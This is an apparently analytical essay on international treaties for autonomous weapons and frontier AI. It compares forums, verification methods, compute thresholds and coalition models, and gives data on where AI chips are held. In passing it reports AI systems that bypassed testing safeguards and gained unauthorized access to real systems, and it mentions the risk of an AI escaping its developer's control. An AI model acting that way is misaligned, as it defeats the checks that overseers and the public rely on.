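Both plans assume that the US and Chinese governments will change their positions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan, the scenario stipulates that America makes good choices but requires its rivals to behave realistically. Semafor reported that AI accelerationists, who want faster development, had already rejected the plan's premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

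### How the two problems compare

| Feature | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on a frontier AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many states and firms, even volunteers | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Easier |
| Definition | Words about what a weapon can do | A number that soon goes out of date | Easier to write, harder to maintain |
| Visibility | Software inside a drone | Data centres and rare chips | Easier, at least for now |
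| Military value | High and proven in combat | Potentially higher, with economic value too | Harder |
| Harm | Mostly to opponents and bystanders | Possibly to the country that builds it | Easier, if governments believe it |
| Industry | Some drone makers want looser rules | Leading company heads ask for rules | Somewhat easier |
| Speed | New designs within months | Needs about a third as much training computation each year for the same ability | Harder |

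Frontier AI has far fewer makers than autonomous weapons. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years. A treaty could therefore begin with the United States and China, but it would have to add other countries later. It would also need an arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

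Frontier AI has few makers, which also makes each one's participation more important. Dozens of states could adopt useful rules on autonomous weapons for their own armies, but a frontier AI treaty would limit very little if none of its members had a frontier laboratory.

Defining the subject should be easier than it was in Geneva, because negotiators can compromise on numbers more easily than on words. If one government wanted a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations and another wanted 10²⁶, they could settle on 10²⁵. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such a number in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

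However, a ceiling on training computation is only a proxy for the dangers people are worried about. It does not directly measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power when it is used. Inspectors could not use the MIRI draft's own definition of superintelligence, an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, because nobody could safely test for it.

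### Can inspectors check it?

Inspectors would have far more to look at than with software inside a drone, because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces. In an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimated that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. He estimated that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

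The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both figures come from a group that wants the agreement, and the second depends on how much the secret project's methods improve during that decade.

Sceptics can point out that little of the technology is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals rely on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". These include meters on chips that record how much computation they perform, and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic and estimates that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys the technical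 feasibility of ways to track and check AI chips. It does not cover consumer graphics chips or the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be what governments object to most.

Counting chips also fails to detect better training methods. A researcher may need only a modest number of chips to test one, and a rival cannot see the discovery from a satellite. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), on the grounds that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. These measures become less useful as AI systems take over the research, since nobody can expect a company's own model to report a violation. Even *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which supports verification, acknowledges that better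 algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make checking much harder.

Verification can also expose secrets. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. A Chinese inspector who reads an American company's training code to confirm that it is legal also learns how the company trains its models. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to remove data from a site, but they would still remember what they saw.

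These objections are stronger against some rules than others. Inspectors can check that a data centre is switched off with a visit and an electricity meter. They need much more access to check that it is serving customers rather than training a new model, and more still to check which methods a permitted training run uses. Governments could verify a crude limit with people on site well before monitoring built into the chips is ready, but crude limits are the most expensive for companies and the hardest to win political support for.

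### What governments would give up

Limits on autonomous weapons take away some of an army's options on the battlefield, but a government that accepts limits on frontier AI may also lose economic growth, scientific results and an advantage in cyber operations. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would end that lead, so it is hard to see the present administration signing it.

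China might see the bargain differently. Astral Codex Ten argues that Beijing is losing the race, so a treaty that froze the race would improve China's position. But American officials will also think of this argument, and it gives them another reason to refuse.

The strongest reason for hope is that a laboratory which loses control of a powerful model may damage its own country first. Its government therefore has a selfish reason to want limits on everyone, including itself. Russia had no comparable reason to accept a protocol in Geneva, because a country that sends an autonomous drone across a border does not expect to be its victim.

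That reason matters only if governments believe in the danger, and the worst predictions about frontier AI concern models that do not exist yet. The signatories of the September Call cited AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems. Kratsios knew about such incidents but concluded that the United States should share the technology's benefits with its allies rather than constrain it.

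Industry's attitude is also more helpful than in the weapons talks, but only up to a point. The company heads at the Security Council asked for common standards and cooperation. Such rules would also bind their competitors, so a careful company would no longer lose business to a careless one. These requests do not amount to support for the MIRI draft, which would stop the same companies from training larger models. Aguirre wants licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI that improves itself, because he thinks the companies have already lost control of their products.

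### Ten meeting days a year

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that, as training methods improve, developers need only about a third as many operations each year to reach a given level of ability. The Group of Governmental Experts met for about 30 days between its mandate of November 2023 and the Review Conference three years later. At the estimated rate, the computation needed for a given ability fell about 27-fold over those three years.

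This is an average across language models released up to 2023, so it leaves out any later speed-up from AI systems that help with the research. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about as much improvement by itself as two years of ordinary progress.

The same arithmetic would also weaken a treaty after states have signed it. Inspectors who monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s in the first year would need to monitor anything larger than one H100 within three years to keep the same level of safety. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research and allows the limits to be changed quickly. The head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. Under the Geneva rules, 128 parties would have to accept any comparable change.

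Gan's model describes another way speed could break an agreement. Suppose two countries freeze their best models but keep building data centres, and the weaker country is six months behind. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it could no longer learn much from a leader that had stopped advancing. After two years of new chips, it would need less than six months. The leader would have less and less time to notice the cheating and respond, so both countries would have to spend more on monitoring.

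In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout. Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Plan A gives the two countries joint control over new chips, so they could slow the growth in computing power, and on Gan's reasoning they would probably have to.

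Slow talks are therefore a bigger problem for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons. A Geneva protocol adopted in 2028 could still apply to the drones of 2028, because its definition would not depend on a particular design. A training limit that negotiators chose in 2026 and adopted in 2028 would allow models far more capable than they had in mind.

### Is Geneva the right comparison?

Scher and colleagues cite the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before it spreads, but they note that the protocol does not try to prevent anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. A frontier AI treaty would have to control what companies make, whatever they intended to do with it. The protocol is the CCW's best success, but it does not offer much of a model for this. Neither does the latest draft from the Group of Governmental Experts,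 which dropped its paragraph on manufacturing.

Most of the other precedents in the MIRI draft are nuclear, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American–Soviet agreements on missiles and warheads. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that these are the better comparison, since two rivals negotiated the missile treaties directly and sent inspectors to each other's bases. Barrot's reference to the atom also fits frontier AI better than the Austrian foreign minister's "Oppenheimer moment" fitted drones, because data centres, like enrichment plants, are large and expensive and depend on equipment that few suppliers can make. And Russia, which did most to obstruct the Geneva talks, is not one of the two leading AI powers.

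But the nuclear precedents mostly concern how rivals enforce an agreement once they want one. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent for putting a mechanism in place does not show that it will work. The Geneva talks stalled at an earlier stage, over whether the military powers wanted new limits at all, and better chip tracking would not settle that question. In the autumn of 2026, the United States took much the same position on both subjects. It wanted voluntary guidelines for autonomous weapons and no new global structure for AI.

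## Which forum would suit a frontier AI treaty?

Limits on training frontier models would probably have to begin as an agreement between the United States and China that other states could join later. Testing standards and incident reports could start in a larger forum. Many people who have given up on the Geneva talks would prefer that willing states negotiate a treaty and decide by vote. That approach has produced bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, but the United States, Russia and China have joined none of them.

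Each of the five main routes has led to at least one arms agreement.

| Route | Who sets the mandate | Can one state block? | Precedent | Time to agree | How parties check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus body | All members together | Yes | Chemical weapons ban, 1992 | About 12 years | International inspectors |
| General Assembly vote | A majority of UN members | No | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013; nuclear ban, 2017 | Over six years; seven months | States' own reports; existing nuclear inspections |
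| Stand-alone process | The willing states | No | Landmine ban, 1997; cluster munitions ban, 2008 | 14 months; 15 months | States' own reports and campaigners' monitoring |
| Small club | The founders | Usually | Nuclear export guidelines, 1978 | About three years | Each member polices its own exporters |
| Rival powers first, others later | The rivals | Any of the rivals | Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | Nearly five years | Each side's own sensors |

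### The calls to leave Geneva

On the day the Review Conference ended, several supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons called for a different forum. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would now have to act elsewhere. He also quoted Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, who thought the outcome called into question "the viability of the current negotiating framework". None of them named a forum.

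The idea of moving the negotiations to another forum was at least five years old. Human Rights Watch (2021) had asked states to start negotiations elsewhere if that year's Review Conference refused a mandate. *An Agenda for Action* (Human Rights Watch, 2022) described how to do it. States would commit to the goal before joining, decide by vote, set a deadline, and let campaigners and international organisations take part.

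Governments have been more cautious than campaigners. Tariq Rauf, the former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to leave, but he expected their decision to depend on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028. The 2025 statement by 42 states was also about negotiating within the CCW, so endorsing it did not commit a government to negotiating elsewhere.

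The main reason to stay in the CCW is that the military powers attend. Some governments also told Human Rights Watch privately that they feared leaving would look like bad faith after they had spent years asking the CCW to do more. Others might worry that a treaty made outside the UN would carry less authority or neglect security. Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate elsewhere without giving up their seats in Geneva, and that the 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", not the only one. It also pointed out that the landmine ban had 164 parties in 2022, compared with the CCW's 126.

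That answers the concern about legitimacy well, but the concern about the military powers less well. Human Rights Watch points out that more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the talks to ban them, along with two-thirds of the producers and users. These are shares of countries rather than of weapons, and the United States, Russia and China were all absent.

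States can also bypass the veto without leaving the convention. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots pointed to Article 8, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a proposed protocol. By September, the supporters seemed to have that majority.

Article 8 would remove the veto over the mandate, but this route might still fail. Some states might hesitate to support a conference that Russia and the United States oppose. Once it opened, Russia could again insist on consensus, and so perhaps veto the text, because states must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which passed without a vote.

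### How willing states banned landmines and cluster munitions

The landmine talks of 1996 and 1997 worked because the organisers controlled who could negotiate. Human Rights Watch describes two conditions for taking part. Governments could attend the first meeting in Ottawa, in October 1996, only if they had endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban, and 75 did. To take a full part in the final talks, they then had to sign a second declaration committing them to negotiate the treaty by the end of 1997, while governments that did not sign could only observe.

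Delegates had held four preparatory conferences by the time they met in Oslo in September 1997 to negotiate the landmine ban, and nobody in a negotiating seat could argue that a ban was unnecessary. Changing the draft required a two-thirds majority. The United States took part and asked for a geographical exception, looser definitions and terms that would have delayed the treaty's start. In the CCW, it could have withheld its agreement until it got these changes, but in Oslo it didn't have the votes to pass them. The delegates adopted the ban without ever holding a vote, and 121 states signed it that December, but the United States stayed out.

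Norway used the same method for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a ban by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin.

The drafting also differed from Geneva's. Norway and a few other states wrote the text and revised it after each conference. Unlike the negotiators who worked on Elmer Schialer's proposal in November 2026, they did not use square brackets to show every government's preferred wording. A government that wanted a weaker sentence had to persuade the drafters or find enough votes, rather than add its own version and wait.

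Some of the states that helped lead earlier weapons talks could also organise a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven states proposed a negotiating mandate in October 2026, and all except Panama had helped lead the talks on landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. They would contribute less to a frontier AI treaty, because none of them is home to a company that trains frontier models.

The compliance checks in these two bans would not suit frontier AI either. Parties report to the UN Secretary-General on their stockpiles and clearance work, and campaigners look for violations. This is reasonable for landmines, because they leave victims and physical evidence, and a country that hid a few thousand would gain little. A secret training run could give a country a large advantage and leave no evidence for campaigners to find.

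### Two treaties through the General Assembly

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common rules for selling conventional weapons abroad, shows how a treaty's supporters can escape a deadlock. The General Assembly started work on it in December 2006. In 2009, the United States agreed to negotiations on condition that the conference made decisions by consensus. The conference met in July 2012 and failed when the United States, followed by Russia and others, asked for more time.

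The Assembly called a final conference for March 2013 under the same rule, but also asked the conference's president to report back immediately afterwards. On the last day, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions.

The order of the two stages mattered because negotiating by consensus first brought the world's largest arms exporter into the drafting and produced a text it could vote for. The vote then had to override only three states, which had a small share of the trade. In Geneva in 2026, Russia and the United States were the states resisting a treaty, so a similar vote would have overridden the governments that the consensus rule was supposed to keep in the talks.

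The 2013 vote did not determine which states would join the treaty. Russia, China and India abstained, though China joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

Supporters of the nuclear ban went through the General Assembly from the start. After three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, 138 states voted in 2015 to set up a working group. The next year, 123 voted to hold a negotiating conference. Delegates met for one week in March 2017 and three in June and July, then adopted the treaty. One state abstained, and only the Netherlands voted against, an objection that would have blocked the treaty under a consensus rule.

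The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks. Human Rights Watch sees this as an advantage because nobody was there to oppose ambitious provisions. But the talks were quick partly because the states with the most to give up were not negotiating. The treaty requires its members to keep their existing nuclear inspections, and it postpones the choice of who would verify disarmament by a nuclear power that joined.

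A frontier AI conference without the United States and China would have the same gap, and it would matter more. Delegates could adopt a rule allowing inspectors into large data centres, but most of the centres' owners and their governments would not have agreed to it.

### Does leaving a consensus body solve the problem?

Moving negotiations out of a consensus body removes each state's veto over the mandate and the text. A state can still refuse to ratify, and its refusal can keep the treaty from entering into force if the treaty requires that state's ratification.

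Delegates negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body in Geneva, where India blocked the final text. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and 30 years later some of them, including the United States, China and India, have not. Bypassing India's objection in the Conference did little to bring the treaty into force, because India was one of the 44.

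The treaty's negotiators included the list because several nuclear powers did not want to be bound while others remained free to test. The leading AI powers would have the same worry. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept a limit on training that did not bind the other from the same day. A treaty adopted by vote would therefore need a similar clause to attract them, and that clause would again give each of them a veto.

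Although the test-ban treaty has not entered into force, states have built most of its worldwide monitoring network, which has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. Governments could likewise develop ways to count chips and measure training runs before any AI treaty takes effect.

Consensus bodies can also produce strong treaties. The Conference on Disarmament finished negotiating the ban on chemical weapons in 1992, after about 12 years of talks. Under the treaty, inspectors visit military sites and commercial chemical plants. One reason the talks finally succeeded is that the United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest owners of chemical weapons, had agreed in 1990 to stop making them and destroy most of their stocks.

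These cases suggest that leaving a consensus body works when the treaty can achieve its purpose without the states blocking it. The Arms Trade Treaty did not depend on Iran, North Korea or Syria. The landmine ban had value without the United States, Russia and China because each country that gave up mines made its own land safer.

But a treaty among willing states can weaken when its members feel threatened by a state outside it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026 because of the danger from Russia, which had never joined. A limit on frontier AI would face this pressure from the start if only one of the two leading powers accepted it.

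### Starting with a few powers

The 1963 test ban began with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which were then doing most of the testing. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. The three governments opened formal talks that October and got stuck on underground tests, because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963, they were asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering at most three.

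In July 1963, the three governments gave up on resolving that dispute and left underground tests out of the treaty. Their negotiators then completed it in Moscow in less than two weeks. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory, so it needed no inspectors. About a hundred other states signed within months, although they had played no part in the Moscow talks. The three governments kept a veto over amendments.

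The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, argued in November 2026 that disarmament can succeed "even during times of deep geopolitical adversity", and the test ban is one of the best examples. But three governments negotiated it in private, rather than in the kind of assembly he was recommending.

The treaty also had limits that matter for AI. France and China refused to join, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. The negotiators had banned only the tests they could check, which left underground testing legal. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and together carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

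An American–Chinese agreement could fail in the same way. If it covered only large training runs in visible data centres, companies would have more reason to look for methods that need less computation. The agreement might still be worth having, since it would gain time and get the two sides used to checking each other, but it would not stop progress.

A small club of countries is a looser arrangement. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and agreed on common conditions for selling nuclear equipment. They published their guidelines in 1978. The club became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It has no treaty, and each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences.

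The equivalent for frontier AI would be a club of the places that supply advanced chips and the machines to make them, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Members could record where chips go and refuse to sell to buyers who would not accept monitoring. Their sales records would be useful evidence under any treaty. A club could also include Taiwan more easily than a UN treaty could, because its guidelines would not require anyone to recognise Taiwan as a state.

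The difficulty with a chip club is China, which would see a club that excluded it as an extension of American export controls. The club could slow Chinese companies, but it would not limit American ones unless the US government chose to. Members of a club can also end up with vetoes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members and decides by consensus, so China, which joined in 2004, has been able to keep India out.

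### What frontier AI favours

The strongest argument for starting with the United States and China is that few countries can train frontier models, so a limit on training needs only a handful of members. A treaty on autonomous weapons needs as many members as possible because the weapons are easier to obtain. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some are "easy to purchase or even to create", even for individuals and criminal groups.

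The need for verification is also a reason to prefer a small forum. Inspections can expose company secrets, so each government would want to negotiate directly over what the other side's inspectors may see. In a conference of more than a hundred states, delegates could not settle such details without revealing some of those secrets to everyone.

Slower routes are also at a disadvantage because the computation needed for a given ability is falling. If it keeps falling to about a third each year, it will fall roughly fourfold in 15 months, the time the cluster munitions ban took, and more than 700-fold in six years, the time the Arms Trade Treaty took. The trend can't be relied on to hold that steadily for six years, but a limit on computation that negotiators chose at the start of such a process would still be useless by the end.

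The stand-alone route does well on this measure and took far less time than the test ban, but the two times are not directly comparable. The landmine and cluster munition talks were quick because governments that disagreed with the goal either stayed away or could not block it. The three test-ban powers spent most of their five years deciding whether they wanted an agreement, and once they did, they negotiated it faster than anyone else.

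Other features favour a wider forum. A pathogen designed with a model's help, or an AI system that escaped its developer's control, would not stay in the country where it originated. States without frontier laboratories therefore have a stake in the rules, and they also want access to the technology. If two rivals made a deal without them, they would have little reason to help enforce it, for instance by reporting unlicensed data centres on their territory.

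The best forum also depends on the rule being negotiated. Governments could agree on a common form for reporting AI incidents in almost any forum, since the reports need not contain trade secrets and wider participation brings in more of them. The same is largely true of common methods for testing models. But only the governments that control the laboratories and chips can make a ceiling on training work.

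A large body that decides by consensus is the least suitable forum for a ceiling. The CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict, so it could not take on most of frontier AI. The Conference on Disarmament has not produced a treaty since the 1990s, and every member would have to agree before it could update the ceiling.

### A sequence of forums

States can take a treaty through several forums, as they did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee of 18 nations. Other governments then obtained changes, including stronger promises to share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and it opened for signature the next month.

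The 1967 and 1968 talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty are a better model than the 1963 test ban for bringing in other states. Those states could bargain over the treaty because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted them to join, whereas they could only accept or refuse the finished text of the test ban. A frontier AI treaty would also need cooperation from other states, above all chip suppliers and countries with large data centres.

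A similar sequence for frontier AI might have four stages:

- Technical experts from the United States, China and other countries test ways to track chips and verify training runs, as the scientists did for nuclear explosions in 1958.
- Washington and Beijing agree on something narrow that they can already check, such as giving each other notice of the largest training runs.
- Chip suppliers and countries that host large data centres join, which makes hidden projects harder.
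- A wider conference negotiates over shared benefits and how to revise the limits, and the treaty opens to every state.

The countries behind Finland and Norway's statement of September 2026 could start on incident reporting and testing standards without waiting for any of this, either among themselves or through the General Assembly.

In 2026, Trump rejected global governance of AI in the same week that he agreed to an incident channel with Xi Jinping, which gives this order some support. It suggests that a president who refuses a global body may still accept a deal with the one rival that worries him. However, an incident channel is a much smaller commitment than a limit on training.

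The sequence also has a serious weakness. If everything important waits for the United States and China, either can block it by doing nothing. This cuts the number of vetoes from the CCW's 128 to two, but the two governments holding them have the most to give up.

Other states could reduce the danger by preparing a text in the meantime. The General Assembly could convene a conference on frontier AI by majority vote, where delegates could draft the rules on inspections, thresholds and shared benefits that a later agreement would need. If an accident then persuaded Washington and Beijing to negotiate, they could start from a draft that other countries already supported. The delegates might write rules that neither power could accept, as the drafters of the nuclear ban did. They could lower that risk by inviting American and Chinese experts to the technical sessions, even if the two governments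 refused to negotiate.

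## Would a frontier AI treaty work without the United States or China?

A treaty without the United States could cover little more than a quarter of the world's AI computing power. A treaty without China could cover about nine-tenths, but the American government would be unlikely to accept limits that its main rival had refused. If both stayed out, the remaining states could still set conditions for selling AI models in their markets, but they could do little about how American and Chinese companies train the most capable ones.

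### A worked example

Suppose five states are considering limits on a dangerous activity. As in the example of Underdal's law, each would accept rules only up to a certain strictness, here measured from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban). A and B are reluctant, and the other three are willing. The activity might be spread evenly among the five, or A and B might account for 85 per cent of it.

| State | Ceiling | Share if spread evenly | Share if concentrated |
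|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 50% |
| B | 3 | 20% | 35% |
| C | 7 | 20% | 5% |
| D | 8 | 20% | 5% |
| E | 9 | 20% | 5% |

A crude measure of a treaty's effect is its strictness multiplied by the share of the activity it covers. A consensus treaty covers everyone, but its strictness can't exceed 2, the strictest level A will accept. The three willing states could adopt a rule with a strictness of 7 among themselves, or weaken it to 3 so that B would join.

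| Treaty | Strictness | Effect if spread evenly | Effect if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five states | 2 | 2 × 100% = 2.0 | 2 × 100% = 2.0 |
| B, C, D and E | 3 | 3 × 80% = 2.4 | 3 × 50% = 1.5 |
| C, D and E | 7 | 7 × 60% = 4.2 | 7 × 15% = 1.05 |

When the activity is spread evenly, a strict treaty among only the willing states achieves about twice as much as a weak consensus treaty that includes everyone. When A and B have 85 per cent of the activity, the weak treaty achieves almost twice as much as the strict one. A coalition with a rule of strictness r does better than a universal treaty of strictness c only if the coalition's share of the activity is more than c/r, which here is 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

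This assumes that A would accept some rule. If A's ceiling were 0, consensus would produce nothing and any coalition would be an improvement. In the concentrated case, the willing states should then weaken their rule to bring in B, because B's share is worth more than the strictness they would give up.

The model is simplified in several ways. Companies might move to states outside the treaty, though in the even case more than half of the coalition's activity would have to leave before consensus became the better choice. The ceilings may also depend on each other, since C might accept a rule of 7 only if A did too. Harm may not be proportional to activity. If a single uncontrolled AI model could cause a catastrophe, a treaty covering 60 per cent of training would not remove 60 per cent of the danger. Finally, the model leaves out any effect a treaty might have on the states that do not join.

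### Who has the computing power?

Frontier AI looks much more like the concentrated case. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips have gone. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for everyone else.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
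|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips have gone since 2022 (published October 2026) | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Who owned the chips, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Up to 24% |
| Where the large clusters were, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Forecast of ownership in 2031 | About 69% | About 15% | About 16% |

The Chinese ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the American figure counts only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI also compiled the cluster data. The forecast uses the assumptions in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which puts Europe's share at about 5 per cent.

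China's share is the least certain number in the table. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 12 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, China's share would be about 17 per cent.

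The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's database. A treaty cap on training that neither country accepted would therefore restrict almost no training at first, although it might stop companies from moving to member states later.

On the October 2026 figures, a treaty that every other state joined would cover 28 per cent of computing power without the United States, 90 per cent without China and 18 per cent without either. Even if a treaty without either country banned all large AI projects, a strictness of 10, its effect would be 10 × 18%, or 1.8, compared with 2 for a universal treaty with a strictness of 2. But no universal treaty is available while Trump rejects any international scheme, so the other states' choice is between a small effect and none.

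The 90 per cent figure makes a treaty without China look better than it is. China has little computing power by comparison, but if the six-month estimate by Scher and colleagues is right, it has enough to undo an American pause.

### Do treaties change the states that stay out?

American landmine policy is a good test of whether a treaty can work without the United States, which stayed out of the 1997 ban and has published several versions of its policy since. *United States*, by Landmine Monitor, the research project of the campaign against landmines, shows how often the policy changed. Clinton set a goal of joining the ban by 2006, and Bush dropped it in 2004. Obama banned production in 2014 and limited use to the Korean Peninsula. Trump cancelled those limits in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022.

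American practice on anti-personnel mines changed much less than American policy. US forces laid about 117,600 of the mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, and over the next three decades they used one more, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992 and last made them in 1997. Most of this restraint began before the Mine Ban Treaty existed, although campaigners often credit the treaty with it.

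The design of new weapons offers better evidence of the treaty's influence. Two American systems, Spider and Scorpion, could originally have let a victim set off the explosive, which the treaty forbids. The Pentagon later said that only an operator would be able to set it off, which the treaty allows. The 2022 policy also adopted the treaty's broad definition of a banned mine, which includes mines that destroy themselves after a set time, a type that earlier American policies had exempted.

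US restraint on anti-personnel mines did not last. Landmine Monitor (2025) reported that the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, breaking its own 32-year moratorium on exports. In December 2025, a memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, removed all geographic limits on the use of mines and let regional commanders approve it.

The same memorandum keeps the rules in the CCW's landmine protocol, which legally bind the United States. American forces must still record where they lay mines, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and use only detectable, self-destructing mines when they scatter them from a distance. The Pentagon also kept some voluntary limits, including its refusal to use mines that stay active indefinitely, but it dropped those it had adopted from the Mine Ban Treaty, which the United States never joined.

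The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons has had less effect on the states outside it. The United States, Britain and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has done so. The ban also did not stop China from expanding its arsenal from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in early 2025, by SIPRI's estimates.

A treaty can change a non-member's behaviour when that country has little need for the weapon. The United States could defend most positions without landmines and spent more than $2 billion developing alternatives. Russia expected to need mines, and has used them heavily in Ukraine. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to mines in this respect, because the United States and China both consider it essential to their power.

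### Why five European states left the landmine treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Ban lifted*) and Poland on 20 February (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. After a few new states joined, the treaty has 162 members (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

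Four of the five governments gave their reasons in March 2025 in the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025). They cited the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus, asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border, and promised to keep following humanitarian law. Finland also cited the threat from Russia.

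The treaty's exit rule was meant to keep members in during a war, but it gave states that feared one a reason to leave early. A member can normally leave six months after giving notice, but a state at war must wait until the war ends. The rule already prevented Ukraine from leaving. In July 2025, Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) explains that the five states left while they still lawfully could.

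Russia had never been a member, so its absence does not explain when the five states left. The three Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012, all knowing that Russia had not joined. They accepted the imbalance for 13 to 22 years and left when an attack seemed more likely. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in.

### Does a partial treaty build a norm or handicap its members?

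Supporters of partial treaties argue that members can start without the great powers and gradually make the weapon unacceptable. Global Rift argues that the landmine treaty's norm "reached beyond its members" and that even the major holdouts avoided using mines for years. The treaty also had large effects that did not depend on countries outside it: 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 have cleared every minefield they knew of.

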